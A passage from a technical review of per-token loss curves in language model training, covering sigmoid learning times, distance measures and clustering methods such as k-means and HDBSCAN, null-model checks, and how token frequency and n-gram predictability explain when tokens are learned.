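| English questions and answers | 0.796 | 0.298 | 1.000 |
| Reasoning | 0.806 | 0.289 | 1.000 |
| Code | 0.855 | 0.358 | 1.000 |

Learning times varied much more. On average, the model learned tokens in books, papers and general web text first, then those in mathematics and knowledge-heavy text, and finally those in reasoning, question answering and code. It also learned tokens later if they were rarer or required more context. The trend with context continued into the group for which the model needed more than 256 preceding tokens to recover 90 percent of its full-context performance.

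Another test of the reconstruction used a much smaller model, with 19 million parameters trained on 3 billion tokens, under four combinations of training data and tokenizer. The reconstructed speed of improvement matched the measured one with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.955 to 0.988.

The arithmetic experiment is a cleaner test because the researchers control the difficulty. Each example is a chain of additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23, and the model trains only on the final answer. Answer tokens that required longer chains improved later, as intended. After alignment, one shape accounted for 86.3 percent of the energy (total squared size) of the average pulses at different learning times, and two shapes accounted for 94.8 percent. Neither the size nor the sharpness of the drops showed a strong trend with learning time.

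Wang and colleagues used learning times to choose training data. They fitted sigmoids to a billion tokens from a reference run and ranked passages by the share of their tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Then they resumed training at step 2,000 with more of the top-ranked passages and fewer of the bottom-ranked ones. The validation loss fell 11 percent faster than with the original mixture. A second policy, which kept adjusting the mixture throughout training, gave a speedup of about 1.12 times. The same idea produced speedups of 2.3 to 5.6 times in the arithmetic task, where the drops came earlier but their peaks didn't get consistently higher.

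### When the average pulse misleads

These results are good evidence that learning times vary widely and are useful, but weaker evidence that the loss curves of individual tokens share a shape, because nearly all the comparisons are between averages.

Suppose that the loss on every token in one domain falls by 2, 4 and 2 bits over three consecutive intervals. In another domain, the loss on half of the tokens falls by 8 bits in the middle interval and doesn't change in the other two, while the loss on the other half falls by 4 bits in the first interval, stays flat in the second and falls by 4 in the third. The average drops in the second domain are also 2, 4 and 2, so the cosine similarity between the two averages is 1. Yet no token in the second domain has a curve like those in the first, and half of the second domain's tokens have curves that drop twice.

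The domain table shows a sign of this, because the averages for code and English knowledge are more alike than typical tokens from the two domains. The median sharpness is 0.358 for code and 0.264 for English knowledge, and two single pulses with those values would have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. But both domain averages match the overall average to within rounding, so their similarity to each other must be at least 0.998.

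The high R² values have a similar limitation, because the reconstruction requires only that the mixture of shapes doesn't change with learning time. For example, if the loss drops instantly for half of the tokens learned around step 5,000 and slowly for the other half, and the same mixture recurs at step 50,000, then the average pulse is the same at both points and the reconstruction works perfectly.

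Psychologists have known for decades that averaging can hide the shapes of individual learning curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites William Estes's warning that a smooth average curve can arise from infinitely many kinds of individual curve. *Slow or sudden*, a review of animal learning, describes how group averages hid how quickly many animals went from novice to expert. Aligning the curves by learning time, as Wang and colleagues do, removes the differences in timing, but averaging still hides any remaining differences in shape.

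The sigmoid's pulse always has one hump, so when a token's loss drops, pauses and drops again, the fit either merges the two drops into one broad hump or misses one of them. A one-step model therefore can't show how many tokens have two drops. Wang and colleagues show 50 raw curves with their fits, spread across all of training, but they picked examples with a strong signal. The median fitted drop in their data is only about 0.8, far smaller than in most illustrations, so noise must be a much bigger problem for the typical token.

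Wang and colleagues reject the idea that single tokens follow power laws, mainly on the basis of selected curves. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion using OLMo-2 models. It reports that no obvious formula fits all tokens, but that power laws approximate a substantial fraction of the curves well. Both groups may be partly right, since either formula can fit a noisy curve with a modest drop.

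*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect slow declines. It argues that when a model must learn to put most of its probability on a few tokens, the standard way of computing probabilities and loss makes the loss shrink as a power law with an exponent of 1/3. At that rate, halving the loss takes eight times as much training. A token's loss could therefore keep falling gradually for a long time without the model forming any new mechanism.

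A fair test would fit a one-step sigmoid, a two-step sigmoid and a power law to each token's curve in one run, then measure their errors on the same token's curve in another run. Extra parameters would reduce the error only if they captured a pattern that recurs in the second run. Researchers can already do part of this test with the million curves that Wang and colleagues released, by fitting on alternate checkpoints and testing on the rest.

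### If timing is all that differs

If the claim holds for single tokens, aligning their curves by learning time before clustering would remove almost every difference between them except the size of the drop, and a clustering algorithm would mostly sort noise. Without alignment, the algorithm would group tokens by learning time. Because the distribution of learning times is roughly a smooth power law, the boundaries between clusters would be arbitrary, and the clusters would largely reproduce the trends with frequency and context length.

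A shared mechanism would have to produce a local peak in $p(\tau)$, meaning a surplus of tokens with nearly the same learning time. Induction heads should produce one early in training. Comparing a histogram of learning times with a smooth curve through the neighbouring bins is a simpler way to look for such a peak than clustering, but it would not identify which tokens belong to the surplus and which just happened to improve then.

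Even differences in sharpness can reflect differences in timing. Wang and colleagues fit their sigmoids against the training step, while Chang and colleagues fit their splines against its logarithm. A drop that takes 5,000 steps covers a tenth of the training so far at step 50,000 but a hundredth at step 500,000. If drops have the same width in steps, late ones will look much sharper on a logarithmic axis, and an algorithm that groups curves by sharpness will again group them by learning time.

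Very narrow bins are unlikely to be reliable. Wang and colleagues trained two models on the arithmetic task with different mixtures of difficulty and compared the order in which 5,955 test examples improved. The two orders correlated at 0.87 but agreed less closely for examples learned late. Narrow bins of tokens learned early may therefore recur across runs, while tokens learned late need wider bins.

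The claim can also hold for most tokens but fail for the interesting ones. The rises of more than 2.5 bits that Chang and colleagues found are too large for a one-step model to fit, and similar rises occurred in all five runs. Clustering by shape is most useful for curves like these, so it makes sense to fit the sigmoid first, describe the well-fitted tokens by learning time and drop size alone, and cluster the full curves of the rest.

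## Choosing a distance and a clustering algorithm

A clustering algorithm groups whatever its distance measure places close together, so the choice of distance largely decides what the clusters mean. Four invented loss curves, in bits, show how much depends on it:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Token B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
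| Token C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Token D | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The losses on tokens A and B both drop by 5 bits between checkpoints 2 and 3, though B's loss is lower throughout. C's loss starts and ends at the same values as A's but drops two checkpoints later. D's loss rises exactly when A's drops. Someone looking for tokens that improved together would want A close to B.

Euclidean distance on the raw losses puts A closer to C than to B. A and B differ by 3 bits at all six checkpoints, so their distance is √(6 × 3²) = 7.35. A and C differ by 5 bits at only two checkpoints, so their distance is √(2 × 5²) = 7.07.

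### What to feed in

One remedy is to cluster on the *change* in loss from each checkpoint to the next. A and B both become (0, −5, 0, 0, 0), so the distance between them is zero. Kangaslahti and colleagues also list the option of using the magnitude of the change. This ignores the sign, so D would become identical to A and B as well.

Using changes in loss between consecutive checkpoints has two drawbacks. First, a curve that drops one checkpoint after curve A is as far from A as a curve that drops three checkpoints after it. Second, changes are noisier than raw losses. Suppose each of 222 readings has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. Delaying a 5-bit drop by four checkpoints adds 100 to the squared distance between two raw curves, and noise moves that squared distance by about 10 either way. With changes, the delay adds 50 and noise moves the squared distance by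 about 26. Smoothing the curves first, or taking changes over several checkpoints, partly offsets these drawbacks.

Fitted parameters are the most compact input. In terms of learning time (in checkpoints) and drop size, A and B are both (2.5, 5), C is (4.5, 5) and D is (2.5, −5). But the two parameters have different units, so if learning time is in training steps, a gap of 2,000 steps outweighs any difference in bits. The usual fix is to divide each parameter by its standard deviation, which arbitrarily sets how many steps count as much as one bit. If only learning time matters, no clustering algorithm is needed. Wang and colleagues sort tokens by learning time into learned, early-learning, late-learning and unlearned.

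### Level, scale and training time

If raw losses are the input, the next decision is whether to remove each curve's level. Subtracting each curve's mean makes A and B identical. It also reduces the distance between A and C from 7.07 to 5.77, because a curve that drops late has a higher mean (6.33 for C, 4.67 for A), so the subtraction removes part of the timing difference. Subtracting the final loss avoids this, but a single reading is noisy, so it is better to subtract the average loss over the last few checkpoints.

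Dividing each centred curve by its standard deviation also removes scale. A 10-bit drop and a 1-bit drop at the same moment then look the same, which makes sense if a mechanism can help some tokens more than others. But the division also magnifies noise in nearly flat curves. A token whose losses are (0.08, 0.08, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03) becomes identical to A, although its loss fell by only 0.05 bits, probably for no reason. Tokens whose losses barely change have to be removed first, or the clusters will fill up with noise.

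Euclidean distance counts every checkpoint equally, so the checkpoint schedule implicitly determines how much weight each stage of training gets. Of Pythia's 154 public checkpoints, 133 come after step 10,000. If two otherwise identical curves each fall by 5 bits, and the drop first shows at step 1,000 in one and step 3,000 in the other, the curves differ at two checkpoints and are 7.07 apart. If the drops first show at steps 50,000 and 100,000, the curves differ at 50 checkpoints and are 35.4 apart. On a logarithmic scale of training steps, the first pair of drops is farther apart, because 3,000 is three times 1,000 and 100,000 is only twice 50,000.

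To use logarithmic time, a researcher interpolates each curve at points evenly spaced in the logarithm of the step. This usually suits language models better than linear time because so many tokens improve early, but interpolation can't replace checkpoints that nobody saved. Steps 1 to 1,000 also take up more than half of Pythia's logarithmic axis, so the grid should start at around step 100 unless the study is about the first moments of training. Chang and colleagues' checkpoints are already close to logarithmic after the first few thousand steps and need little adjustment.

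### Which distance answers which question

Correlation compares how two curves move around their own means and ignores level and scale. It is 1 for A and B, 0.5 for A and C, and −1 for A and D. For curves that have been centred and divided by their standard deviations, Euclidean distance $d$ and correlation $r$ carry the same information:

$$d^2 = 2T(1-r)$$

Here $T$ is the number of checkpoints. For A and C this gives √(12 × 0.5) = 2.45.

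Absolute correlation drops the minus sign, so A and D become a perfect match. This is useful for finding a change in the model that helps some tokens and hurts others. But each cluster then mixes falling and rising curves, so its average may be flat. Splitting such clusters by sign before interpreting them avoids this problem.

*Dynamic time warping* stretches curves in time to align them. Each reading can match several consecutive readings in the other curve, as long as the order is kept, and the distance is the smallest total mismatch over all such alignments. A's two 8s match C's four 8s, and A's four 3s match C's two 3s, so the distance is zero. This property is useful to speech researchers because people say the same word at different speeds, but here it hides the only difference between A and C, which is when the loss falls. Limiting the stretch to one or two checkpoints allows for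 some jitter while still counting larger differences in timing.

| Distance | A–B | A–C | A–D | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, raw loss | 7.35 | 7.07 | 12.25 | Were the tokens equally hard at each checkpoint? |
| Euclidean, mean removed | 0 | 5.77 | 11.55 | Did the losses move by the same number of bits at the same time? |
| Euclidean, change in loss | 0 | 7.07 | 10 | Did the same jumps fall between the same checkpoints? |
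| 1 − correlation | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | Did the losses move in proportion, whatever the size? |
| 1 − absolute correlation | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Did they move at the same time, in either direction? |
| Dynamic time warping (absolute differences) | 18 | 0 | 30 | Did the losses pass through the same levels, at any time? |

Correlation on logarithmic time is a sensible default for studying shared mechanisms, once the flat curves are removed. Raw Euclidean distance, the default in most software, is a poor choice because it mostly sorts tokens by difficulty.

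### K-means

*K-means* divides the curves into $k$ clusters, where the researcher picks $k$ in advance. It starts with $k$ curves as provisional centres and assigns every curve to the nearest centre. Then it replaces each centre with the average of its assigned curves and reassigns every curve. It repeats these two steps until no curve changes cluster. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between curves and their centres.

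We can run k-means on the four raw curves with $k$ = 2. If A and C are the starting centres, B joins A and D joins C. No curve changes cluster after that, so the algorithm stops with a total squared distance of 77. If A and D are the starting centres, B and C both join A, and the algorithm stops with a worse total of 89.3. K-means cannot get from this answer to the better one, so it is standard to run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest total.

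The better answer also has odd pairings. It groups A with B, even though A's nearest neighbour is C, and groups C, a falling curve, with D, a rising one, because both are high in the middle. K-means minimises a total over all the curves, so two curves can share a cluster because the alternatives would make that total higher.

In *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, McInnes and Healy (2017) object to k-means because it needs the number of clusters, $k$, in advance, implicitly assumes that clusters are roughly bell-shaped, and assigns every point to a cluster. They distinguish *partitioning*, which assigns every point to a group, from clustering, which looks for natural groups and may leave points out. With $k = 20$, k-means will divide a set of curves into 20 groups even if the set has no natural groups. They also consider the common methods for choosing $k$, such as looking for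 a bend in the plot of total distance against $k$, subjective and hard to apply.

Whether arbitrary cluster boundaries matter depends on the purpose. In *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024) wanted a smaller but varied set of examples for fine-tuning a model on mathematics. They recorded the loss on each of 262,040 examples while fine-tuning a 70-million-parameter model, clustered the raw curves into 100 groups and drew about equally from each group. A larger model fine-tuned on 30,000 examples chosen this way did better than one fine-tuned on the full set, and the result held up well across different numbers of clusters. Arbitrary boundaries are fine for this purpose because even an arbitrary partition spreads the sample over the range of curves. The robustness of the result is therefore not evidence for or against natural groups in the curves.

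### HDBSCAN

*HDBSCAN* (Hierarchical Density-Based Spatial Clustering of Applications with Noise) finds dense regions separated by sparse ones. It doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, and it can leave points unassigned. Eight tokens with learning times of 10, 11, 12, 13, 20, 21, 22 and 40 thousand steps are enough to illustrate McInnes and Healy's procedure.

The algorithm begins with each token's *core distance*, the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. (This $k$ has nothing to do with the one in k-means, and software usually calls it "minimum samples".) With $k$ = 2, the core distance is 1 for the token at 11 and 19 for the token at 40. It then replaces the distance between each pair of tokens $a$ and $b$ with the *mutual reachability distance*:

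$$d_{\text{mreach}}(a,b) = \max\{\text{core}(a),\ \text{core}(b),\ d(a,b)\}$$

This pushes isolated tokens further away and stops a few stray points from forming a bridge between two dense groups.

Next the algorithm joins all the tokens using the set of links with the smallest total length. In the example, the links from left to right have lengths 2, 1, 2, 7, 2, 2 and 19. The algorithm then removes the links, starting with the longest. The *minimum cluster size*, here 3, is the fewest tokens a cluster can have. Removing the link of 19 leaves the token at 40 on its own, so it becomes an outlier. Removing the link of 7 leaves a group of four and a group of three, which both become new clusters. Removing the links of length 2 leaves only groups of fewer than three tokens, so both clusters end.

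The last step is to choose which levels of this tree to report. HDBSCAN gives each cluster a *stability* score, which is the total time its members stayed in it, measured in 1/distance. The group of four appeared at a distance of 7 and dissolved at 2, so it scores 4 × (1/2 − 1/7) = 1.43. The group of three scores 1.07. Their combined score is higher than the 1.05 of the undivided group they came from, so HDBSCAN reports the two small clusters and one outlier.

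With a minimum cluster size of 4, only the group of four is large enough when the link of 7 breaks. The algorithm treats it as the continuation of the original group and marks the tokens at 20, 21 and 22 as outliers, though they are as close together as before. An outlier may therefore have an ordinary curve that belongs to a group smaller than the minimum. If the minimum is too low, the algorithm can report chance clumps as clusters, because a million noisy curves contain many such clumps of ten or twenty. For users who want small, uniform clusters, the hdbscan software library also offers "leaf" selection, which reports the smallest accepted branches of the tree instead of the most stable ones.

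Kangaslahti and colleagues chose HDBSCAN because it marks outliers and handles clusters of different density. They set the minimum cluster size to 150 for 5,000 arithmetic tokens and 300 for 12,600 tokens of English, and set minimum samples to the number of tokens divided by 15. They tuned these settings on the arithmetic task, where the right labels were known, and kept similar proportions for English. For 5,000 tokens, the core distance is then the distance to the 333rd nearest neighbour. A group of 200 tokens with identical curves would pass the minimum cluster size, but HDBSCAN wouldn't treat it as dense because each member's 333rd neighbour lies outside the group. With a million tokens, the same rule would use the 66,667th neighbour, and HDBSCAN would probably miss a skill as narrow as completing a repeated surname.

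They also discarded the outliers. That is reasonable, but a homogeneity score then describes only the remaining tokens, so the share of outliers should be reported with the score.

Computing time limits the choice of distance. *FISHDBC* (2019) explains that building the full graph of distances takes time proportional to the square of the number of points. A million tokens form half a trillion pairs. McInnes and Healy's faster version avoids this, but only for certain distances, including Euclidean distance. The fastest way to cluster by correlation is therefore to standardise the curves and use Euclidean distance. Reducing each curve to a few spline values or principal components first also helps, because fast neighbour searches lose most of their speed advantage in hundreds of dimensions.

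### Are the clusters real?

An obvious way to check a clustering is to run the same pipeline on a second training run and compare the results. The *adjusted Rand index* measures how often the two clusterings agree on whether a pair of tokens belongs in the same cluster. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

Arbitrary clusters can also pass this check. Suppose learning times vary smoothly, with no groups at all, and the algorithm cuts the tokens into an early half and a late half. If the times follow a bell curve, the between-run correlation of 0.84 in the data of Chang and colleagues would put 82 percent of tokens in the same half in both runs. The check therefore gives good reason to discard unstable clusters but only weak evidence for keeping stable ones.

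Resampling tests whether a cluster depends on a few particular tokens or checkpoints. A researcher repeatedly draws half of the data, clusters it again and records how often each pair of tokens ends up in the same cluster. If several tokens come from the same passage, the researcher should draw whole passages, because the tokens' shared context would otherwise make the clusters look more stable than they are. Clustering on the odd-numbered checkpoints and then on the even-numbered ones will expose groups that one unusual checkpoint created. These checks can't rule out a smooth continuum either, for the same reason as before.

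Checking whether the clusters are real requires a comparison with data that contain none. Shuffling the readings within each curve is an easy way to make such data, but the comparison is nearly useless because shuffling destroys the smoothness of the curves along with the groups. Any real curves will cluster better than the shuffled ones, even if they contain no clusters.

A much harder test keeps everything except the fine coincidences in timing. The one-step description by Wang and colleagues suggests a realistic null model: a large set of S-shaped drops with smoothly varying times. To build one, a researcher can:

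1. Fit a sigmoid to each token's curve and keep its plateaus, drop size and sharpness.
2. Shift each learning time by a random amount, say up to 20 percent either way. This blurs any narrow peak but keeps the broad tendency of, for example, rare tokens to improve late.
3. Add noise taken from the errors of the original fits. Errors that many tokens share at one checkpoint should stay shared, or the simulated data will be too clean.
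4. Cluster the simulated curves with exactly the same settings, and repeat the whole procedure a hundred times or so.

If the simulated curves form as many clusters as the real curves, and those clusters are as stable and leave as few outliers, the original clusters are only slices of a continuum. If a real cluster has no counterpart in the simulations, its members improved within a narrower window than the broad trends would produce. The cluster could still consist of tokens with the same frequency, and ruling that out requires separate controls. A single sigmoid can't fit curves that rise and fall several times, so for these a researcher can shift the whole smoothed curve instead.

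### Tests against known labels

A more direct check is to cluster data whose correct groups are already known. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) did this early on with LEGO, a synthetic reasoning task. Each example defines five variables in a chain (r = 1, y = not r, b = not y, and so on), lists the definitions in scrambled order, and asks for the value of one variable. The skill is that variable's position in the chain, so there are five skills.

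They trained a 125-million-parameter model in ten runs of 6,000 steps, each with a different random mixture of the skills. At 120 checkpoints in each run, they measured the loss on 500 validation examples. They joined each example's loss histories end to end into a row of 1,200 losses, then ran k-means with five clusters to try to recover the skills. For comparison, they also clustered *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text internally.

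| Input to k-means | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Losses from ten runs | 61.0% |
| Trained model's embedding of the last token | 38.4% |
| Pretrained model's average embedding | 25.2% |
| Pretrained model's embedding of the last token | 24.8% |
| Sentence-BERT embedding | 23.9% |

Random guessing among five equally common skills would score 20 percent, so three of the embeddings are almost useless here. The loss histories work far better but still put about two in five examples in the wrong group.

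Varying the data mixture across runs can separate skills whose loss curves coincide in a single run. Suppose that two skills make up equal shares of the training data and the model happens to learn both at step 2,000. Their curves coincide, and no distance or algorithm can separate them. In another run, the first skill is four times as common as the second, and the model learns them at steps 1,000 and 4,000. Now their curves differ, while examples of the same skill still move together in both runs. Repeating the original mixture with new random seeds would average out noise but leave the coincidence in place. Changing the mixture is a small experiment, so curves that move together across mixtures come closer to evidence of a shared mechanism than curves that match in one run.

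Chen, Roberts and colleagues don't report the accuracy for a single run or for ten runs with one mixture, so the size of this benefit is unknown. Some mixtures may also have contributed little. In a separate experiment with one unbalanced mixture, the average loss on four of the five skills was still within 0.03 nats of the loss for a coin toss after 6,000 steps. Runs like that would give those four skills nearly the same flat curve, which could explain many of the errors. Ordinary pre-training runs, including the five by Chang and colleagues, usually share one mixture. Getting the same benefit for natural text would require training several small models on different blends of, say, news, fiction and code, and joining the curves.

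Later tests of curves from a single run are less encouraging or harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues checked whether their clusters of mathematics problems matched topic labels that the algorithm hadn't seen. A single topic dominated most clusters, more so than when they clustered the embeddings of a much larger fine-tuned model. That is impressive for a 70-million-parameter model, but topics also differ in format, length and difficulty, any of which could shape the curves. Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the gradients of two examples with similar curves can differ. If the gradients are similar, training on either example pushes the weights in a similar direction, so a tight bound would strongly support clustering by loss. However, the bound includes a term for the curvature of the loss that remains even when two curves are identical, so the theorem allows examples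 with matching curves to have different gradients.

In image classification, *CTRL* (2022) clusters the loss curves of training images into two groups to find wrong labels. On average, mislabelled images have clearly higher losses for most of training. But the curves also depend on the image's class, and individual curves fluctuate a great deal, so the clustering can easily group images by a property nobody was looking for.

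This happened when Kangaslahti and colleagues clustered the losses from one run of their arithmetic model and recovered digit positions but not carrying. The best cluster for carrying had a homogeneity of only 0.514, and clustering on changes in loss raised it to 0.524. Both figures are close to chance. If the digits are uniformly random, 45 percent of tens digits and 49.5 percent of hundreds digits receive a carry, so a cluster of such digits formed without regard to carrying would score about 0.47. Clustering on the loss decomposed by direction in weight space reached 0.973. The training run therefore contained the information about carrying, but the ordinary loss curves were too strongly ordered by digit position for the algorithm to find it.

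## Checking whether a cluster reflects only frequency and predictability

Digit position dominated the clustering in the arithmetic task. In ordinary text, the properties most likely to dominate are how common a token is and how predictable it is from the few tokens before it. A researcher can compute both from counts in the training data, and so can measure how much of a clustering they account for without looking inside the model.

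### The n-gram phases

Early in training, a language model's predictions resemble token frequencies, then bigram probabilities, then those of longer n-grams. *LensLapse* (2026), which describes a browser tool for viewing predictions at successive checkpoints, gives a small example using the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". At step 16, the probabilities are nearly uniform. By step 512, very common tokens dominate. The probability of "the" peaks in mid-training, before "the" gives way to "Tokyo".

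Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, measured how far the predictions of four models were from frequencies and from bigram probabilities. All four models first moved towards the frequencies, then away from them while still approaching the bigram probabilities, and later moved away from those too. The early move towards frequencies made the loss for a rare word such as "lollipop" worse than chance, so it isn't just a by-product of better predictions. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) also reports an early correlation with frequency that quickly dropped, after which the model resembled a bigram model more than any longer n-gram model. Chang and colleagues' five runs most resembled token frequencies around step 1,000, and then 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-grams in that order.

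Michaelov and colleagues found the same order in models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, in three architectures and with two training corpora. At each checkpoint, they used a regression to predict a word's log-probability from its frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context. The weights of these quantities go through three phases:

1. The weight of frequency climbs steeply to a peak, while the weight of 5-gram probability dips slightly below zero.
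2. The weight of frequency falls and the weight of 5-gram probability rises.
3. Both level off. In larger models, frequency ends with less weight and 5-gram probability with more.

A possible reason for this order comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. The further apart two tokens are, the more weakly they are correlated. Suppose the strongest correlation at a distance of $n$ tokens shrinks as $n^{-\beta}$. In a training set of $P$ tokens, random sampling noise in such correlations is about $P^{-1/2}$, and a model can't make use of a correlation smaller than the noise. The longest useful distance is therefore

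$$n^*(P) \approx P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

Doubling that distance takes $2^{2\beta}$ times as much text, or four times as much if β is 1. To test this, Cagnetta and colleagues trained models from scratch on different amounts of text and measured the loss separately for each context length. The curves looked very different, but rescaling them with exponents measured from the text made them nearly coincide. Each point came from a separately trained model, not from a checkpoint of one run, so the theory explains the order of the phases better than their exact timing.

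If this is right, the timing of learning depends on the text itself. Predictions of tokens that need a similar amount of context will tend to improve at similar times, in line with the trend that Wang and colleagues measured, even if the model predicts those tokens in unrelated ways.

### How much text features explain

Chang and colleagues used linear regressions on all million tokens to predict measurements of the curves, averaged over the five runs. They added six text features one at a time:

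- the logarithm of the token's frequency
- the logarithm of its 5-gram probability, after removing the part that frequency predicts
- the logarithm of the context length
- the average log-frequency of the tokens in the context
- the variety of tokens that appear near it in the training data, adjusted for frequency
- its part of speech, together with its position within a word.

With so many tokens, every feature was statistically significant, so the more useful figure is how much of the variance each one explains.

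| Measurement | Frequency alone | Added by 5-gram probability | All six features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of acquisition | 76.3% | 0.1 points | 78.1% |
| Final loss | 26.8% | 32.5 points | 61.2% |
| Fluctuation late in training | 24.8% | 5.0 points | 31.5% |
| Forgettability | 8.3% | 14.9 points | 27.2% |

Frequency is the main predictor of a token's age of acquisition, but it predicts forgettability, the total rise in a token's loss curve, much less well. Similar frequency is therefore quite likely to explain a cluster of tokens that improved at the same time, and much less likely to explain a cluster of tokens that share an unusual rise.

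The table understates the role of 5-gram probability in forgetting, because frequency went into the regression first and the regression attributed to it all the variance that both could explain. Given their correlation of 0.632, 5-gram probability alone would explain about 23 percent of the variance in forgettability, the same as the two features together. Frequency thus seems to matter for forgetting only because it is part of what makes a token predictable. For age of acquisition, 5-gram probability alone would explain about 28 percent, nearly all of it through its correlation with frequency. The calculations here and in the next two subsections use the published figures but are not in the paper.

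The other features add little. Tokens with longer contexts tend to be acquired slightly later and forgotten more. Part of speech and position within a word add 1.4 points for age of acquisition and 2.8 for forgettability. Determiners are the most forgettable part of speech and interjections the least. Pieces of longer words are more forgettable than tokens that form a whole word. Interactions between the numerical features add less than 3 points for any measurement.

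### How much is left to explain

It would be wrong to conclude that mechanisms could explain the other 22 percent of the variance in age of acquisition, because some of it is noise that differs from run to run. The correlation between runs lets us estimate the share that is reproducible. If single runs correlate at $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the expected correlation between the average of $k$ runs and the average of another $k$:

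$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

For age of acquisition, $r$ is 0.84, so an average of five runs has a reliability of 4.2/4.36, or 0.963. About 96 percent of the variance is therefore reproducible. The features explain 78 percent, which leaves roughly 18 points of reproducible variance unexplained. For forgettability, $r$ is 0.79 and the reliability is 0.950. The features explain 27 percent, which leaves roughly 68 points unexplained.

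Because variance is in squared units, the 18 percent left unexplained corresponds to a standard deviation 43 percent as large as the original one in age of acquisition. That leaves plenty of room for groups of tokens to improve earlier or later than their frequency suggests.

This remainder also doesn't measure how much shared mechanisms matter. It includes any effect of the text that a linear regression on six features misses, such as the effect of phrases longer than five tokens, the subject of the passage or a nonlinear relationship with frequency. If a mechanism mostly helps rare tokens, the regression would attribute part of its effect to frequency, which could make the remainder too small.

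The estimates apply to averages of five runs. With a single run, noise would make up more of the variance, so the same features should explain only about 68 percent of it for age of acquisition and 23 percent for forgettability. Similar figures from one Pythia run therefore wouldn't be evidence that frequency matters less in Pythia.

### Age of acquisition favours frequent tokens

The 76.3 percent figure may also partly reflect how age of acquisition is defined. A token counts as acquired once its loss falls below the halfway point between chance and its minimum, and a model that has learned only token frequencies can already reach that point for common tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a minimum of 2 bits, the halfway point is 8.8 bits, or a probability of 0.22 percent. Any token with that minimum and a frequency above about 0.2 percent therefore counts as acquired once the model has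 learned how common it is, whatever the context.

In general, the probability a token has to reach is the geometric mean of chance and the best probability it ever gets:

$$p_{\text{cut}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{best}}}{V}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.0022$$

By a common rule of thumb, the word ranked $r$ in English has a frequency of about $0.1/r$. About 45 words would be frequent enough to reach their halfway mark through frequency alone, and together they make up over 40 percent of running text. For example, the "of" in "in front of the house" has a frequency of perhaps 2 percent, which corresponds to a loss of 5.6 bits, so it counts as acquired during the frequency phase, before the model has learned anything about "in front". A token that occurs once in a million has a frequency-based loss of about 20 bits, so it can't reach its halfway mark until the model uses the context.

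Some of the relationship with frequency is surely real. In their earlier study, Chang and Bergen moved the cut-off from 50 percent to each of the other multiples of 10 percent, and more frequent words still reached it earlier. But the relationship flattened among the most common words, and they suggest that these words may be hitting a floor, as the calculation predicts.

With losses averaged over many occurrences of each word, frequency alone explained 91 to 94 percent of the variance in age of acquisition in language models, compared with about 1 percent in children learning English. The figure for tokens in context is lower, at 76.3 percent, which makes sense because averaging over contexts removes most of what context contributes.

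A fairer measure would replace chance with the loss that each token's frequency implies. For "of", frequency implies a loss of 5.6 bits and the minimum is 2 bits, so the halfway mark is 3.8 bits, which a model can't reach by learning frequency alone. The search for a crossing should start after the frequency phase, because an untrained model's loss on a very rare token may already be below the new mark. It also makes sense to exclude tokens whose loss never gets well below what frequency implies, since they have no drop whose timing can be measured.

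### Predicting losses is not the same as explaining curves

The regressions of Michaelov and colleagues fit even better. Depending on the model, the three quantities explain 86 to 98 percent of the variance in log-probabilities when the weight of frequency is at its peak. The share explained then falls, but after the first steps of training (at most 128) it never drops below 50 percent. The regressions fit almost as well on words left out of the fitting, and the fit changes little when the n-gram counts come from a different corpus.

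However, each regression compares different words at one checkpoint, while clustering depends on how each token's loss changes between checkpoints. Text features that explain most of the variance in every regression may therefore fail to predict the clusters. For example, suppose the features fix a basic level of difficulty for each token, which never changes and has a variance of 12 (in squared bits) across tokens. The loss on each token also drops once by 2 bits, at checkpoint 3 for a random half of the tokens and at checkpoint 6 for the rest. At checkpoints 3 to 5, these drops add a variance of 1, so the features explain 12/13 of the total, or 92 percent. At all other checkpoints they explain 100 percent. But the features don't predict which half a token belongs to, and a clustering algorithm should separate the two halves.

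The regressions can also fit poorly even when frequency explains every cluster. This would happen if each token had its own fixed level of difficulty, unrelated to any feature, but frequency determined exactly when its loss dropped.

The regressions also get new weights at every checkpoint. They describe the phases very well, but they don't predict when the weight of frequency will peak.

Finally, the choice of test words probably raises the figures. The words come from single sentences with no capital letters after the first word, and each word is a single token. This keeps the comparison between models clean, but it excludes names, pieces of longer words and anything that repeats from an earlier sentence. The "haven" in the councillor's name would be excluded for all three reasons. Frequency and 5-gram probability would probably explain less in ordinary documents, where induction heads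 can copy from more earlier text.

### Predicting cluster membership from the text

A more direct check is to train a classifier to predict a token's cluster from text features alone. The classifier should allow for nonlinear relationships, since a cluster may contain tokens from a middle band of frequencies. It should be tested on passages and vocabulary items that it hasn't seen, or it may just memorise which cluster each vocabulary item belongs to.

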